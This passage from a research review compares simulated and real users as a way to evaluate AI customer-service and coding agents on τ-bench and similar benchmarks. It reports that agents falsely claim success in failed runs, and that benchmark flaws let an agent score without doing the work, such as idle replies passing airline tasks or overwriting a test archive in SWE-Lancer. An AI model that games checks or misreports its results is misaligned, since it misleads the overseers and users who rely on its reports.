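The gap between the two groups of Americans is larger. After accounting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the odds of success. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

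Seshadri and colleagues compared Black speakers of African American Vernacular English with white speakers of another dialect, so the results don't show that dialect itself causes the gap. The agent made the right tool call with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for the Black speakers, against 25.2% for the white speakers. It may have misunderstood the Black speakers, or they may have asked for something different from what the instruction required, but in either case a single simulated user can't match both groups.

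### Who was at fault

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched by difficulty. The agent alone was at fault in 22 of the conversations with simulated users and 11 of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 18 and 28, respectively. A developer who sees only simulated failures would work mostly on the agent's errors and learn little about how it handles misunderstandings.

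If those failures are typical, the agent alone caused a failure in about 24% of all simulated conversations but only about 13% of those with people. In that case, the agent did worse with people because they strayed from the task more often, in ways it didn't or couldn't correct, rather than because it made more mistakes of its own.

### Does simulation underestimate hard tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look worse than they are on the hardest tasks and better than they are on moderately difficult ones. On the three tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time. On the three tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with US participants 39.0% of the time.

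The first of these results is weak evidence, because the levels are based on success with simulated users. The hardest level starts at 0%, so any success with real people makes the simulation appear to underestimate success. The agent will also have failed some of these tasks five times through bad luck, since it would fail all five runs of a task with a true success rate of 20% about a third of the time. Even new runs with the same simulated user would probably bring the rate above zero, an effect known as regression to the mean.

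A simple model shows how large the effect could be. If the true success rates of tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would succeed in 14% of later runs, and tasks with five successes would succeed in 86%. Averaged over the six possible success counts, the calibration error would be 8.6 points even if people behaved exactly like the simulated user. That is more than half of the 15.1-point error for US participants and nearly three-quarters of the 11.7-point error for speakers of Standard American English.

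Regression to the mean doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, since the same model predicts a drop only to 57%. However, that level has only three tasks and 15 simulated runs, so the 60% could easily be off by more than 10 points. To settle the question, researchers would have to define difficulty with one set of simulated runs and compare the results from real people with a second set.

The same problem affects an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, which the researchers take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But a task with a true success rate of 50% would change levels in about three out of four repetitions even if the prompt stayed the same.

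### The full benchmark with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. Three people attempted each task, producing 495 conversations. The agent was GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues then ran the same agent with 31 simulated users.

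The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the user, with a highest success rate of 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and describe four differences in behaviour that may explain it.

The simulated users wrote more uniformly and politely than people did. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, versus 29.0% of people's.

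Simulated users also gave more information at once. In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and zip code, the human participant wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

Simulated users expressed doubt and certainty at different rates than people did. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write like a user, rarely hedged and was far more likely than people to express certainty.

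Finally, people complained more when something went wrong, while many simulated users politely tried another approach. GPT-4o suggested an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. This comparison is the least certain because Zhou and colleagues counted such phrases in all messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine these differences into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. For each feature of behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the simulated value m with the human value h:

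similarity = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. They average the features within each of the four kinds of behaviour, which gives D₁ to D₄. The index is then

index = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + E + 100 × (1 − calibration error)] / 6

Here the calibration error is a fraction, and E measures how closely the simulated user's survey answers about the agent match people's. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of human participants scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with each other in the same way.

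The calibration errors, taken separately, are less alarming than the index. Two groups of people differed by 8.1 points, probably mostly by chance, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from people by the same amount. For 22 of the 31 simulated users, the calibration error was below 14 points. The overall gap can't be larger than the calibration error, so it was also below 14 points for those 22, which makes the 14-point gap between 63.6% and 77.8% an extreme case.

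A simulated user can also give about the right success rate without sounding like a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had one of the lowest index scores, 60.3, because its style was so unlike the participants'. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest, 73.5, but a calibration error of 17.2 points. It is therefore doubtful that politeness and long sentences make simulated customers easier to serve. Early disclosure is a more plausible cause, but no experiment has changed it alone and compared the results with those from real people.

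### Where the two studies agree and differ

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 retail | 115 retail, 50 airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Participants | Four countries | United States |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50.0% | Up to 77.8% |
| Calibration error with GPT-4o as the user | 15.1 points (US) | 9.6 points |

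In both studies, the average result was better with simulated users than with people in the United States, and simulated users were at least twice as likely to write something polite. In both, the result also depended on which model played the user.

The calibration errors differ between the two studies, even though GPT-4o played the user in both. The agents were different, but the researchers' definitions of difficulty probably also contributed. Zhou and colleagues used the average success rate over all their simulated users, which is much less affected by chance than five runs with one simulated user. They combined the difficulty levels into a single error, so their study neither confirms nor refutes the claim about hard tasks.

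They also used an LLM judge to discard conversations in which participants had carelessly played their role or answered the survey. This filter probably raised the success rate with people, and the gap might have been wider without it. The 63.6% applies to customers who make a reasonable effort to follow the script.

The studies also differ in the people they cover. Zhou and colleagues provide the better estimate of the average gap on τ-bench, but two-thirds of their participants were white and 89% spoke mainly English. The results by dialect suggest that the gap can be larger for some customers than such an average indicates.

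### When the customer and the grader disagree

All these success rates rely on τ-bench's grader, and participants often disagreed with it. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Of the runs the grader failed, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of the runs it passed, they judged 33% failed or only partly successful. In total, they disagreed with the grader on about 230 of 495 conversations. The overall rates don't show these disagreements because participants and the grader both counted roughly two-thirds of the runs as successes.

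The participants may have been wrong, because they saw the conversation but not the database and could not tell whether a refund had gone to the wrong card. Customers may also be satisfied with an agent that breaks the policy to give them what they want. Advani found that many failed runs end with the agent claiming success, and a customer has little reason to doubt that claim.

The grader isn't always right either, partly because some of the tasks have faulty answer keys. It also gives full marks both for carrying out a request and for correctly refusing one. The survey let participants answer that a policy had prevented the agent from completing the task, and the grader passed 81% of the runs with this answer. If Zhou and colleagues count these answers among the 33%, some of the disagreements are cases in which the agent correctly refused a request.

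LLMs can't easily replace people in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use it again. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Participants could see some of the agent's intermediate steps in the chat window, which may have made the agent seem less human to them.

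### Predicting what one particular person will do

Some developers want to predict how specific customers will behave, as well as the average success rate. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tested this kind of prediction with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Forty people each used Rufus for two shopping tasks, such as finding a monitor for under $400. Sun and colleagues then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a persona for each participant, based on surveys about their background, personality and shopping habits, and had each "digital twin" do the same tasks in a browser.

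The twins had an F1 score of 0.9 for matching the participants' decisions on whether to buy something. This measure combines missed and false purchases, and 1 is perfect. But every participant found something to buy, so a program that always bought something would have scored at least as well as the twins, which put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions.

The twins chose the same product as their participants in only 1.3% of cases. They wrote a similar number of messages, but the sequences of their actions had an average similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins looked at more recommendations and asked more follow-up questions. They were also less varied as a group, since 45% of their choices were duplicates, compared with 23% for people.

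A low match on individual products is not surprising when a shop sells hundreds of monitors, and even the same person might choose differently on another day. Sun and colleagues did not measure how consistently people choose, so it is unclear how closely a twin could match them. The difference in feedback is more revealing. The twins mostly praised how well Rufus organized its recommendations, so a company that asked only them would have missed one participant's annoyance that Rufus got their gender wrong and suggested the wrong clothes.

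### Attempts to make simulated users more like people

Stronger models are not reliably better simulated users. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, newer GPT models tended to score higher on the index, but newer models in other families did not. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the small Claude 3 Haiku. Developers train these models to be helpful assistants, which involves being thorough and polite, but many customers don't behave that way.

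Several groups therefore train models on the user's side of the conversation. UserLM learned from real chats to predict the user's next message. HumanLM learned to match the goals, opinions and emotions behind people's messages. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants appear to perform substantially worse with UserLM than with models prompted to play the user, and attributes this to UserLM's greater realism.

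A lower score can also result from a poor simulated user. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or people, and the agent did worse with each of them than with real participants. UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the index and a version of HumanLM scored 46.9. Zhou and colleagues attribute these results to the models' poor instruction following. For example, UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

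Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) address this problem with UserLM-2.0 in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They first trained a model on real users' messages, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for fooling a detector trained to distinguish simulated users from real ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. Without this retraining, the model learned to fool the detector by keeping its messages within a narrow range of lengths, and did not become more natural.

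A conversation counts as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly, has no basic flaws such as copying the instruction, and at least one of three detectors classifies it as real. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulated user, 13.0% for UserLM-8B and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among real conversations, 80.2% were valid.

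The improvement is large, but the test is lenient, and the detector trained specifically to recognize UserLM-2.0 usually did. Only 12.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid when the task had seven pieces of information, and many τ-bench instructions contain at least seven. Gul and colleagues also studied only ordinary chats, in which the assistant had no tools, and did not compare success rates with simulated users to those with real people.

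Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people in *MIMESIS*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to act as the user, using real conversations and people's accounts of what they had been thinking. They then rewarded it for 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as adding requirements late or refusing to answer a question. On τ-bench, its calibration error was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 as the user. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three leading models as the user, compared with the 63.6% the paper reports with people as users.

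That 63.6% is identical to the figure from Zhou and colleagues, as are several other human reference values, but they measured it with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of the gap reflects GPT-5.5 being a better agent, and GPT-5.5 might succeed with people more than 63.6% of the time. In that case, MIMESIS would be a more difficult customer than real people, because GPT-5.5 would do only about as well with it as GPT-5.2 did with people. A new trial with people and GPT-5.5 would show which explanation is right.

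Changing the prompt is cheaper than training a model, but it has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, this had the following effects:

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
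| Messages expressing doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated user became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it expressed too much doubt, and both the calibration error and the index got worse. The test covered only one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

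Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. The conversations contained no obvious cultural references, and each version determined its own difficulty levels, so these changes may be largely due to chance.

Another option is to use several simulated users with different weaknesses. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks. Combining models that behave differently came closer to the range of real behaviour than using one alone. The comparison covers only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether such a mixture would predict success rates better.

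### The case for simulation

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for quick, repeatable experiments, and the time needed to test with real people is a strong argument for using them. Seshadri and colleagues allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, running all 165 τ-bench tasks eight times would take about 200 hours of people's time for a single agent, which is too slow for a developer checking whether a one-line prompt change broke anything. Developers would also constantly need new participants, because someone who has already done a task knows what the agent will ask.

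Simulated users might also rank agents correctly even if the scores are too high, since adding 10 points to every agent's score doesn't change their order. *AutoSim* (2026) provides some evidence for this from conversational search. A language model judged how relevant search results were, and its judgments ranked search systems in much the same order as judgments from NIST, the US standards institute. Agreement reached 0.91 on Kendall's τ (a measure of rank agreement unrelated to τ-bench), which means that over 95% of pairs of systems were in the same order. The same model was unconvincing as a searcher, writing messages that averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users.

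But judging search results is simpler than holding a conversation, where each side responds to the other. Some agents may benefit more than others from customers who volunteer everything, and Chong and colleagues showed that changing the persona can reverse the ranking of two agents. Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated users rank agents as real people would, since each tested only one agent with people.

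Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see if the ranking holds. This would work best for large differences between agents. With 165 conversations per agent, the margin of error for a success rate near 64% is about ±7 points, so a small trial can't confirm the order of two agents that are 3 points apart.

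### People who play customers

The participants in both τ-bench studies were also playing the role of customers. They had no real purchase to return and no money at stake, and they learned what they wanted from a page of instructions. Real customers may be more persistent, angrier or less clear about what they want.

Participants acting as customers can also cause failures that real customers couldn't. A participant who misreads the instruction and picks the wrong keyboard fails the task because the answer key allows only one, whereas a real customer would get the keyboard they picked. Participants alone were at fault in 28 of the 45 failed conversations that Seshadri and colleagues examined, so the success rate with people may partly measure how carefully paid participants read. An agent could therefore do better with real customers than with these participants, and the simulated score could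 be closer to the success rate with real customers than either study suggests. A trial with real customers would avoid this problem, but without a task instruction to grade against, someone would have to find out what each customer had wanted.

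## How the quality of a simulated user is measured

Recordings of real users avoid the problem of role-play because those users had their own goals. But recorded messages, like scripted ones, stop fitting once a new agent behaves differently. For example, if the real user complained about a missing button and the new agent includes it, a simulated user that repeats the complaint is wrong, and the recording has no correct next message to use for comparison.

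Some researchers compare a simulated user's messages with a real person's only while the conversation still matches the recorded one. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) tests how well simulated searchers predict a real person's next query. *UXBench Pro* (2026) has a simulated user take over 150 real conversations partway through, and compares what it writes with what the person wrote. This comparison is fair for the first message after the takeover, but less fair for later ones if the assistant's replies differ from those in the original conversation.

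In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) instead adapt the recording by modeling what a coding agent's user wanted, what would have satisfied the user, and what prompted each request. To check that their simulated user adapts, they replayed sessions with agents told either to avoid or to repeat the actions the real user had objected to. The agents that avoided those actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

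### Rankings, populations and individual users

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) divides the quality of a simulated user into three parts. The researchers, from UCLA and the AI evaluation company Arena, use recorded sessions in which people had agents build apps, games and other files.

Ranking agreement means that simulated users rank agents the same way real people do. In one pair of replays, the user wanted a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files, and the other delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect", so its feedback can't be used to rank one agent above the other.

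Population fidelity means that simulated users as a group behave like real users. In one mismatch, a real gamer reported that a screen overlay was "not updating", while the simulated version of the same gamer told the agent which line of code to fix. Simulated users based on GPT-5.6 Terra included code in their messages 3.46 times as often as real users did.

Replay fidelity means each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it replaces. Group averages can't measure this, since they would stay the same if two simulated users swapped goals. UserProxyBench could check its users against a written task instruction, but a recording of a real person doesn't come with one, so a model has to infer it.

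*UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for online shopping, divides the evaluation into five levels that range from valid output to sequences of actions, personalization and outcomes. It includes 59,378 sessions from 5,768 real shoppers, an average of about ten each, so researchers can follow the same person over several visits.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a suite of measures for their three parts. For ranking agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the user's reactions, and an agent's score is

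satisfaction = (accepted + stopped − corrected − rejected) / number of labels

The suite ranks the agents by this score and compares the order with a reference ranking. Population fidelity is the average of four scores. One compares the mix of message types, such as bug reports and requests for changes, between real and simulated users. It takes the smaller of the real and simulated shares for each type and adds them up. If real users' messages were 50% bug reports and 50% requests for changes, and simulated users' were 30% and 70%, the score would be 30 + 50 = 80 out of 100. The other three scores cover style, reactions to the agent's errors, and how much of the information comes from the user. Replay fidelity averages an LLM judge's scores for goal, requirements and persona.

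### Planting faults to test the measures

A high score on such a measure is useful only if bad simulated users get low scores. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by creating bad simulated users on purpose.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a profile of each real user from the recorded session, covering the user's goal, requirements, style and conditions for stopping. In the control replay, GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent, starting from the real opening message and files. The altered replay used the same session and agent but included one planted fault in the simulated user's setup. Each replay had a fresh copy of the agent and could run for up to 30 user messages.

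A measure should score the altered replay lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues calculated the average difference over all pairs,

average decrease = [(c₁ − a₁) + … + (c_N − a_N)] / N

where cᵢ and aᵢ are the scores of the control and altered replays in pair i. They counted a fault as detected if the whole 95% confidence interval for this average was above zero. For measures that apply to groups, they drew 100 sessions at random, compared the control group with the altered group, and repeated this 200 times. Here, detection required the control group to score higher in at least about 97.5% of the draws. A suite detected a fault if any one of its measures did.

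They applied this test to their own suite and to adapted versions of four others:

- *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses LLM judges to rate how closely the user's messages resemble a real person's and how well the agent did.
- *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to check whether the user's messages are consistent with the goal, profile and knowledge in its prompt.
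- *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded coding sessions into tasks, and measures how much of the original user's intent the simulated user covers and how much it corrects the agent.
- The User-Sim Index compares the behaviour of simulated users with that of people.

The table shows which faults three of these suites detected.

| Planted fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
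|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors | no | no | no |
| Grudge | Stays dissatisfied because the original agent did badly | yes | yes | yes |
| Uncritical approval | Accepts broken work | yes | no | no |
| Early stop | Ends after about half the real number of messages | no | no | yes |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | yes | yes | yes |
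| Wrong goal | Wants a similar but different product | no | yes | no |
| Lost requirements | Forgets requirements not in the opening message | no | no | yes |
| Wrong persona | Writes in a contrasting style | yes | no | yes |
| Wrong language | Switches language after the opening message | yes | yes | no |
| Debugging | Diagnoses problems and proposes fixes | yes | yes | yes |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, VISTA detected five, and the User-Sim Index detected none. The paper's own suite detected all ten. The three suites in the table miss different faults, so a developer who used all three would miss only favouritism.

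Uncritical approval is the most worrying fault, because a simulated user that accepts broken work makes every agent look good. These users scored higher than the controls on all three of VISTA's consistency measures, probably because a user who approves everything and asks for the next item rarely contradicts its own goal. SimulatorArena detected the fault through writing style, but its judge also rated the agents about a point higher out of ten when the user was easy to please. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues combined each suite's measures into one score, groups of uncritical users consistently scored above the control groups on all three suites in the table. A developer who picked simulated users by such a score would end up with the ones that accept broken work.

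### Sorting good replays from bad ones

Detecting a fault is easier when the measure can compare two replays of the same session. A developer who wants to discard bad conversations has only replays from different sessions, some much harder than others. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore set each measure's cutoff so that 5% of faulty replays passed, then counted how many control replays passed. The best measure, from the persona suite, passed 10% of control replays. The best measures from the other suites passed 5% to 6%, about as many as random selection would.

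The persona measure did much better with recordings of real users, keeping 68% of them, compared with 28% for the best other measure. But this test is easier because all the faulty replays were simulated, so a measure can do well just by separating simulated users from real ones.

Sorting whole groups also works better than sorting single replays. When the simulated users favoured an agent in all of its replays, ranking agreement kept 98% of the unbiased groups at the same 5% cutoff, while no other measure kept more than 10%. When the simulated users favoured an agent in half of its replays, ranking agreement kept 32%.

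### How much ten out of ten means

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues chose the faults, sorted them into the same three parts as their suite, and built the suite to fill the gaps they had found in the other suites. Their suite was therefore likely to catch most of the faults. Faults chosen by another group would be a fairer test.

The counting rule also favours suites with many measures, since one successful measure counts as a detection. The User-Sim Index had only one measure in this test. With the wrong persona, it scored the control group higher in 91% of draws, but this still counted as a miss. Some of the authors' own detections are weak. For single replays with an early stop, their best measure scored the control higher in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. Favouritism lowered their ranking agreement by 0.04 on Kendall's τ, which counted as a detection. It lowered SimulatorArena's by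 0.03, which did not count because the confidence interval included zero.

The rival suites were also used outside their original settings. SimulatorArena covers maths tutoring and writing, and the User-Sim Index comes from customer service. Lu, Shea and colleagues designed VISTA for shopping and education support, where every simulated user they tested was already 92% to 100% consistent with its prompt. VISTA also measures how varied the agent's tool calls are and how many different agent failures the simulated user exposes. The planted-fault test left these measures out, though they can matter. In one of VISTA's shopping conversations, a simulated user volunteered account details and the agent completed the return. Another simulated user gave only the order number the agent had asked for, which exposed a flaw in how the agent looks up orders.

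The suite from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also has a serious weakness, because its population score can rise when a fault is added to the simulated users. Groups whose sessions were stopped early nearly always scored higher than the control groups. The researchers explain that the control users wrote more messages than real people, so cutting their sessions short made them look more realistic. Mixed groups, in which 10% to 50% of the replays contained uncritical approval, scored higher than unaltered groups in 63% to 74% of comparisons. The score usually fell only when every user was uncritical. Because one fault can hide another, matching the average behaviour of real users is weak evidence of quality.

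Replay fidelity depends on a sometimes debatable judgment about what the real user wanted. One real user asked for an interesting topic for a YouTube channel and chose alternate history, which the original agent had suggested. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries instead. The judge used by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues rated this as a major change of goal, while the measures from VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues treat this as a failure of those suites. But if the new agent suggested different topics, a real person might well have chosen a different one too.

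Human raters don't settle such questions. Two people tried to pick out the altered replay in each pair and were right 56% of the time, with "unsure" counted as half right. Even when the altered replay was meant to be in the wrong language, they were right only 68% of the time, although an automatic check found that the language had changed in most of those replays. The raters seem to have missed obvious faults, so their low score doesn't show that the faults were harmless, but it doesn't confirm the automatic measures either.

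### Six simulated users compared

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then used their suite to score six simulated users on 351 real sessions. Three of the simulated users were their own, based on the profiles described above. Each part is scored out of 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the parts, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average.

| Simulated user | Ranking agreement | Population fidelity | Replay fidelity | Overall |
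|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

None of the six led in all three parts. MIMESIS came last, although it had a low calibration error on τ-bench in its developers' own test. A simulated user that works for customer service may therefore not work for building software. SimulatorArena's method ranked the nine agents most accurately, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for the profile-based user with Sonnet 5. SimulatorArena's method put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, and the profile-based user put about 26.

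The "right" order is the one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 derived from the reactions of real users in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The same model labelled the simulated users' reactions. If it tends to label polite corrections as approval, it will do so in both sets, and the two rankings may agree even though both are wrong. The formula counts stopping as a sign of satisfaction, but people also stop when they give up. A better reference would come from people who compare the agents' finished work.

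### Sounding human and being useful

In SimulatorArena's original study, Dou and colleagues had 107 people chat with nine AI assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document, and rate the assistants from 1 to 10. This produced 909 conversations. GPT-4o then played each user with the same assistant and also rated the result.

With a plain prompt, the simulated users were too wordy and polite, so Dou and colleagues added profiles of the real users, with details such as message length and how they gave feedback. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as using human participants.

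These figures come from comparing 27 groups, each one assistant at one level of difficulty or with one type of document. A developer looking for the best assistant needs a ranking of the nine assistants themselves. When the nine assistants were ranked, the correlation for tutoring was 0.85 or higher with every method, and a plain prompt did best. For documents, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.47. People had given seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was hardly any ranking for the simulated users to reproduce.

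The profiles may also have made the results look better than they would with new users, because Dou and colleagues extracted them from the same conversations that they then compared with the simulated ones. If a bad tutor frustrated a student, the profile could describe the student as easily frustrated, and the simulated student would then get frustrated with the same tutor. This is the grudge fault from the later study, but here it would increase agreement with people.

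More human-like messages did not always lead to better rankings. For tutoring, the version of the simulated user that an LLM judge found hardest to tell apart from real users had a correlation of 0.63 across the 27 groups, while the version with a correlation of 0.77 was easier to tell apart.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found the same mismatch with success rates. The study used 483 of the human τ-bench conversations collected for the User-Sim Index, in which people succeeded 61% of the time, and kept GPT-5.2 as the agent. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite simulated the user without a persona, the success rate differed from the human rate by 21 points. Two earlier methods, PPol and RealUserSim, add detailed personas. An LLM judge found their users more human-like, but their success rates were off by 34 and about 32 points. The share of failures caused by the user was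 off by more than 60 points with both methods, compared with 12 points without a persona.

Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE, condenses a recorded user's behaviour into a list of numbers, then turns those numbers into written instructions for the simulated user. It can also generate new users. With Gemini, CUE reduced the error in the success rate to 12 points. With GPT-5.4 mini it did about as well as no persona, and with the small model Llama 3.1 8B it did clearly worse. It predicted poorly whether a particular conversation would succeed, with a best F1 score of 0.62, where guessing would give about 0.5.

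Kantharuban and Mueller recommend checking success rates and causes of failure directly instead of relying on how human a simulated user sounds. Their study, like the earlier τ-bench studies with people, covers only one agent, so it does not test the ranking of agents.

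## Faulty tasks and graders, and finding them in the records of runs

If a task is impossible or its grader is wrong, the score isn't meaningful, even with a perfectly realistic simulated user. Princeton notes on its leaderboard that some of τ-bench's original airline tasks refer to dates that have already passed, so no agent can do what the customer wants. In other tasks, the answer key contains a value of the wrong data type, so the grader fails an agent that took the right action.

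*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two problems. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The expired dates violate this because even a highly capable agent fails. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The wrong data type violates this because the grader reports a failure even though the agent completed the task.

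### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

To help developers find such flaws, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of errors and their own experience of building tests. The checklist has three parts:

- Ten items on task validity ask, for example, whether leftovers from one task can affect the next, whether the agent can get at the answers, and whether an automatic solver has shown that the task is solvable.
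- Twenty items on outcome validity depend on what the agent produces. If the agent changes a database, the answer key should include every acceptable end state, and the grader should also look at the parts that should have stayed the same.
- Thirteen items on reporting ask whether the developers disclose known flaws, statistical uncertainty and the results of suitable baselines.

Zhu and colleagues then audited ten benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the flaws they suspected. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The flaws could make scores too high or too low. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything, because it could overwrite the password-protected archive of tests without knowing the password. In OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser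 tasks had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct end state is an unchanged database. An agent that only sends empty replies passes all of these tasks, and its score of 38% is higher than GPT-4o's 35.2%. An agent that also pastes the whole database into the chat scores 40%, because one other task only requires certain text from the database to appear in the agent's messages. In the retail tasks, an agent that does nothing scores only 6%.

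Zhu and colleagues list this flaw under task validity in one place and under outcome validity in another. It fits task validity because the agent passes without knowing the airline's rules, and outcome validity because the grader reports success although nobody has told the customer that the request is impossible. An agent that refuses for the right reason deserves the credit, so other agents' scores are not 38 points too high. But the grader can't distinguish that agent from one that has crashed. The idle agent also gets the same result on every run, so its pass^k is 38% for every k.

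### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

Researchers at Amazon made the most detailed corrections to τ-bench. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a safeguard that asks the user for confirmation before an agent changes the database, because they found that such actions determine most failures. They noticed that errors in the benchmark limited how much improvement it could measure, so they reviewed every airline and retail task by hand.

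Some answer keys contradict the policy. In one airline task, a traveller's flight is delayed, but the traveller doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent must break the policy to pass. In a retail task, the key requires exchanging an item for exactly the same item, which the shop's rules forbid.

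Other keys list the wrong gift card or the wrong passengers, or accept only one of several correct outcomes. For one new booking, the key required zero checked bags, although the policy allowed three free bags and the instruction didn't rule them out.

Ambiguous instructions were even more common. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked a detail that the agent needed. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one.

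By one estimate, these problems capped scores at roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, so a perfect agent would score only about 32 points higher.

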